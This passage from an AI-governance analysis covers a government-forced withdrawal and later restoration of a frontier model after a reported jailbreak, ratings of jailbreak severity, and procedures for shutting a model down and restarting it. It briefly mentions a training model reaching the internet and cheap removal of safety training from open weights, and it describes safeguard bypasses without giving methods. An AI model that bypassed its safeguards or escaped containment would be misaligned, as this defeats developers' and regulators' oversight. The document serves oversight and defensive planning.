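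Amodei wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match. CyberScoop reports that he suggested a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is necessary. OpenAI is less specific about pauses, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment.

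The strongest objection is that officials know less than the developer and act more slowly. After the September incident in which a model in training reached the internet, OpenAI built a control that, according to IT之家, can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. No government department could investigate and issue such an order nearly that quickly. Mowshowitz, who supports regulation, worries instead that compulsory tests and risk reports may be ineffective, because a reluctant company could satisfy the wording of the rules without looking hard for problems.

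These objections are good reasons to let a developer restrict a model without waiting for permission. They are much weaker reasons to let it decide alone that a known hazard is acceptable. That decision usually takes days or weeks, so officials would have time to review it. Independent evaluators could supply some of the knowledge that officials lack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside organisations access to internal models, source code and monitoring systems. The announcement came shortly after California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. Evaluators with that access could tell an authority whether the developer's account of its safeguards is true, if their contracts allow it.

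The company with 10 million requests a day should notify any relevant authority, but it has to make the first decision itself. It would do better to follow O'Brien and colleagues' recommendation to set triggers in advance, and to make some of them automatic where harm could spread too fast for a meeting. For example, the company might decide that two confirmed harmful answers in a week will close the model to unverified users, and that the duty manager can order this at any hour without consulting the sales department.

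## Withdrawing a model and deciding when it may return

A developer that withdraws a deployed model cuts off people who rely on it, sometimes within hours, and must then decide what would justify restoring it. Anthropic had to do both in June 2026, when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release. It brought the model back 19 days later. Much of the account comes from unnamed officials and from Anthropic itself, so the source of each claim matters.

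### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had the same weights as Mythos 5, which only selected cyber-defenders could use, but with safeguards added. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon gave officials its findings on Thursday night and that at least five other companies also called the government. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks.

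On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, without explaining the threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

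The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a government licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the letter, and in October Perez still described it as unpublished. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Bloomberg published it on 16 June, so Anthropic is no longer the only source for its wording.

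Press reports seem to disagree about whether the letter gave a reason. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the same newspaper, says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick named a kind of risk that export law recognises but didn't explain how these models posed it.

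The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reported a call between Amodei and Lutnick that evening. Amodei said the order meant that Anthropic couldn't have the model out at all, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the Journal's unnamed sources are right, a nationality check might not have kept Fable 5 available for long. Such a check is still worth building, because a developer that can sort its customers by country or verified identity can obey a narrow order without shutting everyone out.

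### What each side says happened

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and Amodei had refused to fix it or take the model down. Reece (2026) quotes Sacks as saying the administration acted "reluctantly" and had made "a reasonable safety request".

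Other officials, speaking anonymously, were harsher. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing that a jailbreak could happen (*They screwed us*, 2026). The White House said that Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A person close to Anthropic replied that the organisation was a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any threat of export controls.

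Anthropic said the bypass was narrow. The company had seen it used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that withdrawing models over findings like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

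Anthropic's reported refusal to take Fable 5 down has been confused with a separate claim that it refused to fix the bypass. According to unnamed officials and later press reports, Anthropic resisted requests to take the model down before the order came, and Anthropic doesn't deny this in its statement. The second claim is disputed. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first answered that it would do nothing because the problem wasn't real, while the person close to Anthropic said it had never refused to resolve the issue.

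The parties also disagree about the release itself. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it, but a source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had announced its plans several times and nobody had objected. A developer that wants to rely on official approval should get it in writing, with the official's name and the model version.

The claim about weaker models has more support, but most of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the Amazon report included one case in which Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write an equivalent demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her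 the report, but Mowshowitz had seen nobody dispute her reading.

The government could still argue that a bypass of the safeguards is dangerous even if it led to nothing important the first time. Mowshowitz suggests an experiment that would answer this and would have been better evidence than any of the statements. One group would attack real software through Fable 5 using the reported bypass, while another group attacked it using weaker models. The software would have a flaw that Mythos could exploit and the weaker models could not. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

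Mowshowitz rejects the government's technical case but thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down anyway while it argued. This is good advice for most developers, because a company that pauses its own model for a weekend sets the terms and can end the pause. If it waits for an order, the order may last "until further notice" and cover a second model that nobody has jailbroken, as happened to Anthropic.

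### The legal basis and its critics

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Perez points out that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models and doesn't specify who may halt one. It therefore gave Lutnick no power to stop Fable 5.

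Lutnick relied on export law instead. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries. The second is a poor fit because the ban also covered civilians from countries such as Canada. A more basic problem is that Anthropic's customers use the model remotely and never receive a copy. In three published opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department has treated remote use of software as not being an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department doesn't already have that power.

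The department's best reply is that a foreign rival could copy the model through distillation. *Harvard Law Review* doubts that this is enough, because under the same rules it isn't an export to release a program in machine-readable form to a foreigner inside the US, even though an expert could reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

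Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says governments probably need the power to stop dangerous models, but calls this decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The economist Tyler Cowen, who disclosed that he sits on an Anthropic advisory board, wrote in The Free Press that he feared such moves could cripple AI progress.

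Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a congressional committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law didn't require them to for a letter of this kind. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies.

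Kessler told the committee that companies now know the government has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the route in the executive order. This makes taking part in the scheme much less voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the scheme's standards were still secret in September, more than a month after the White House had settled them. A developer in the US therefore can't be sure what would cause the government to act against a deployed model, or what would satisfy it afterwards. In the EU, the Commission's power to order a withdrawal is at least set out in a statute.

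### What brought the models back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could offer it to a list of approved organisations, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he judged the safeguards appropriate. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Tech Policy Press quotes a passage in the letter that also covers the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July.

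Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because Anthropic knew who would be using it and the government could approve each organisation by name. Fable 5 was meant for anyone with an account, so its return depended on its safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. A blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and the user gets a notice.

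A classifier that stops 99% of attempts offers limited protection if even one success matters. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% figure also takes little testing to support, since about 300 attempts without a success are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the classifier stops more than 99% of them. Most importantly, the figure describes one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a variation that an attacker invents later.

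The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but Anthropic did not say how many more. For the company with 10 million requests a day, even a rise from 1% to 1.5% in the share of requests wrongly blocked would block another 50,000 harmless requests a day. A developer should therefore measure the increase before restart and publish it.

Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the finding is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick ordered the model off the market. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, mentions only an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented".

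Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. An outsider can't tell whether the classifier, these promises or two weeks of daily meetings persuaded the government, and so can't learn from the case what another company would have to show.

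Independent evidence was published only after the model returned. On 29 July, the research organisation FAR.AI released *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compared what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Unlike the 99% figure, this test covered more than one known technique, so it is much closer to the evidence needed to decide whether a model may return.

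### Rating a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious the bypass was. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it proposed rating each jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different harmful tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the method into an attack;
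- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

Anthropic then published a draft scale for cybersecurity, which adds the four scores to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The developer may raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

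Adding the scores makes sense if each one works roughly like a logarithm. Suppose that the expected harm $H$ is the damage from each success $G$, times the number of tasks $B$, times the share of attempts that succeed $W$, times the number of people who have the method $D$. Then

$$\log H = \log G + \log B + \log W + \log D.$$

This also explains the draft's special rule that a jailbreak with zero capability gain gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores would have been, just as multiplying by zero gives zero.

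Suppose a tester bypasses the safeguards of the company's model and gets it to find weaknesses in hospital booking software. No public tool finds these weaknesses, and the model's help would save an expert about a week. The method works on three similar products, but it needs a skilled user and about 30 attempts. The tester took two months to develop it and told only the company. The scores in the table are rough judgements from 0 to 3, where 3 is the most serious.

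| Criterion | When the tester reports it | After the method leaks with a program that automates the attempts | After a public model can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 2 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 | Not scored |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The model behaves the same way throughout. The jailbreak's rating doubles because more people can use the method, then falls to zero because they no longer need it. A company therefore has to rate a jailbreak again whenever a leak or a rival's release changes how many people can use it or need it, and should record the date of each rating.

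The last column is also the weakest part of the scheme, because it measures only marginal risk. If several public models could all do the same dangerous thing, each developer could point to the others as an excuse. Others also have reason to check the scale, because Anthropic drafted it and, by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would have scored zero or close to it.

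In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took up the idea and published version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the scale that security specialists already use for software flaws. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. It is open for comment until 21 December, and it's too early to rely on it. The framework will be most useful once developers and governments agree on how to respond to each rating. Anthropic has promised to start work on countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but it hasn't named a level at which it would withdraw a model.

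### Carrying out a withdrawal

A company can prepare for much of this. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. He found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where someone could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The company with 10 million requests a day should therefore give its duty manager written authority to switch the model off, and rehearse switching it off, including while agents are halfway through a task.

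One person should be able to stop the model, but restarting it should require approval from several people. In the earlier example, a needless day offline cost users about $1 million, whereas a premature restart could expose the public to the hazard that caused the shutdown. The approvers should include someone with no responsibility for sales and, for the worst hazards, an outside evaluator.

After the decision, the company should first preserve evidence. It should keep the exact version of the weights, the classifiers and their settings, the prompts that revealed the capability, the users' logs, and a record of who decided what and when. It should act quickly because many companies delete logs on a schedule. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days. If a company with the same rule found a capability on 1 March but didn't stop the deletions until 26 March, it would have five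 days of records from before the discovery instead of 30. If possessing the outputs is a crime, the company needs legal advice before it copies anything.

It then has to tell people, and they need different things:

- Regulators need the finding, the evidence and the time of the shutdown.
- Cloud companies that resell the model have to switch it off too. Anthropic offered Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own site.
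- Other developers need the method if it might work on their models.
- The person who reported the problem needs an answer, and the freedom to publish once there is a fix.
- The public needs to know which model is off, what replaces it and when to expect news, but not how to get round the safeguards.

Most developers are badly prepared to receive such reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* finds that most leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. It praises Anthropic's programme for Fable 5, which lets anyone report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and share it with other affected companies. That programme covers only cybersecurity and pays nothing for reports.

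A company that withdraws a model because of a demonstrated capability should run the same elicitation on the substitute before sending it 10 million requests a day, since a model trained on similar data may well have the same ability. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it left its other models running, including Opus 4.8. Its own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws that, according to the Amazon report, Fable 5 had found. Anthropic considered the behaviour harmless, but if the government was right that it was dangerous, the withdrawal had not removed the danger.

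Customers who built the model into their own products also have to act. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to find every tool that calls the withdrawn model, including through an alias or an automatic fallback, and to redirect or disable it. They should also record when access ended and what replaced the model, and check that the replacement complies with their own rules and their promises to clients.

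The developer can make a withdrawal easier for customers by returning a clear error message and letting each customer choose the replacement. Silently switching everyone to another model would keep more products running, but some customers would then be relying on a model they haven't tested. A hospital, for example, may have checked only the withdrawn model's summaries of patients' notes. Customers whose work affects safety should have a tested fallback before any emergency, and the developer can require one in the contract. A few days' notice may be reasonable if the hazard is rare and mild, but the developer should withdraw the model without notice if it is helping someone make a nerve agent.

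### What to show before restart

Perez describes the return of Fable 5 as a sequence of steps that depended on evidence, and observes that current rules on stopping AI contain almost nothing about this kind of reopening. None of the forty instruments he surveyed fully specifies when a system may resume operating.

The company should therefore write its own conditions for the model's return, and publish them on the day of the withdrawal if it can. Conditions written later tend to match whatever the engineers have managed to build. The table lists the minimum conditions that would be reasonable for a model that still has the capability in its weights.

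| What the company must show | Evidence that would do | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The known route is closed | Repeated attempts with the original method, with the number of attempts stated | A percentage without the number of attempts |
| Similar routes are closed | Attacks by outside experts who know how the new safeguard works | More tests of the original method |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A measured failure rate for the complete system, compared with a limit set before the tests | The opinion that the safeguards are strong |
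| Lawful users can still work | The share of harmless requests blocked before and after the change | A promise to reduce false alarms later |
| A new failure will be noticed | A rehearsal in which staff detect a planted failure and shut the model down in time | A monitoring plan |

Reopening in stages limits the damage if the company is wrong, but a first stage without visible harm proves little. Suppose the company lets through 1% of its usual traffic, or 100,000 requests a day, and sees no harmful answers in three days. The failure rate could still be as high as one in 100,000, which is 100 harmful answers a day at full volume. And if only verified customers take part, hardly anyone will be trying to get past the safeguards. The early stages are better for finding false alarms and broken software, while evidence about attackers has to come from people paid to attack the model.

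Each stage also needs a rule for reversing it. For example, the company could restrict the model to verified users again after one confirmed harmful answer, and withdraw it after a second. The company should also set a deadline for meeting the conditions, say 90 days. If it misses the deadline, it should retire the model so that customers can switch to another permanently instead of waiting for a return that may never come.

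Government orders to withdraw a model would also be better if they came with conditions for lifting them. An order that stays in force until further notice leaves the developer unsure how to get it lifted, and favors companies that negotiate well. Officials may have to act before they can explain everything, but within a week or two they could tell the company in writing what evidence it must provide and who will judge it.

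### Models that people have already downloaded

Little of this procedure works for an open-weight model, because copies stay in use after the developer stops distributing it, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Once a model's weights are released, the developer can't rely on its built-in safeguards. The Financial Times tested removing such safeguards in May 2026, but doing so has been cheap for years. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. A developer that finds a prohibited capability in released weights should assume that anyone determined to use it can.

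Google's treatment of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, shows how limited a withdrawal can be. In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her. In November, Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, saying it had never intended Gemma to answer factual questions from the public. Developers could still reach it through Google's programming interface, and people who had downloaded the weights kept them. Google had sensibly closed the route by which a casual user was most likely to encounter the fault, but it had not removed the fault from the model.

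A developer may still have some duties after the release. The EU's ban on certain image generators calls for whatever correction is reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, and US law may require a warning if one would help. The developer can also replace the faulty version with a safer one and notify the sites that host copies and the companies it knows are using them. Many of those companies will switch because they want a model that is maintained and lawful, but criminals won't.

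The developer can also help the people the capability threatens. If the model is good at finding flaws in a particular kind of software, the developer can use it to find them first and tell the software's makers. If the model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, the developer can tell companies that sell synthetic DNA which orders deserve a closer look. These measures don't depend on getting the weights back, and for a capability that is already public, they may protect more people than taking down the download page.

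A developer that is unsure about a model can host it for a few months before releasing the weights. During that time, it can watch how people misuse the model and still switch it off. It cannot withdraw the model once the weights are out, so it should decide whether to release them with at least as much care as Anthropic and the government needed to bring Fable 5 back.
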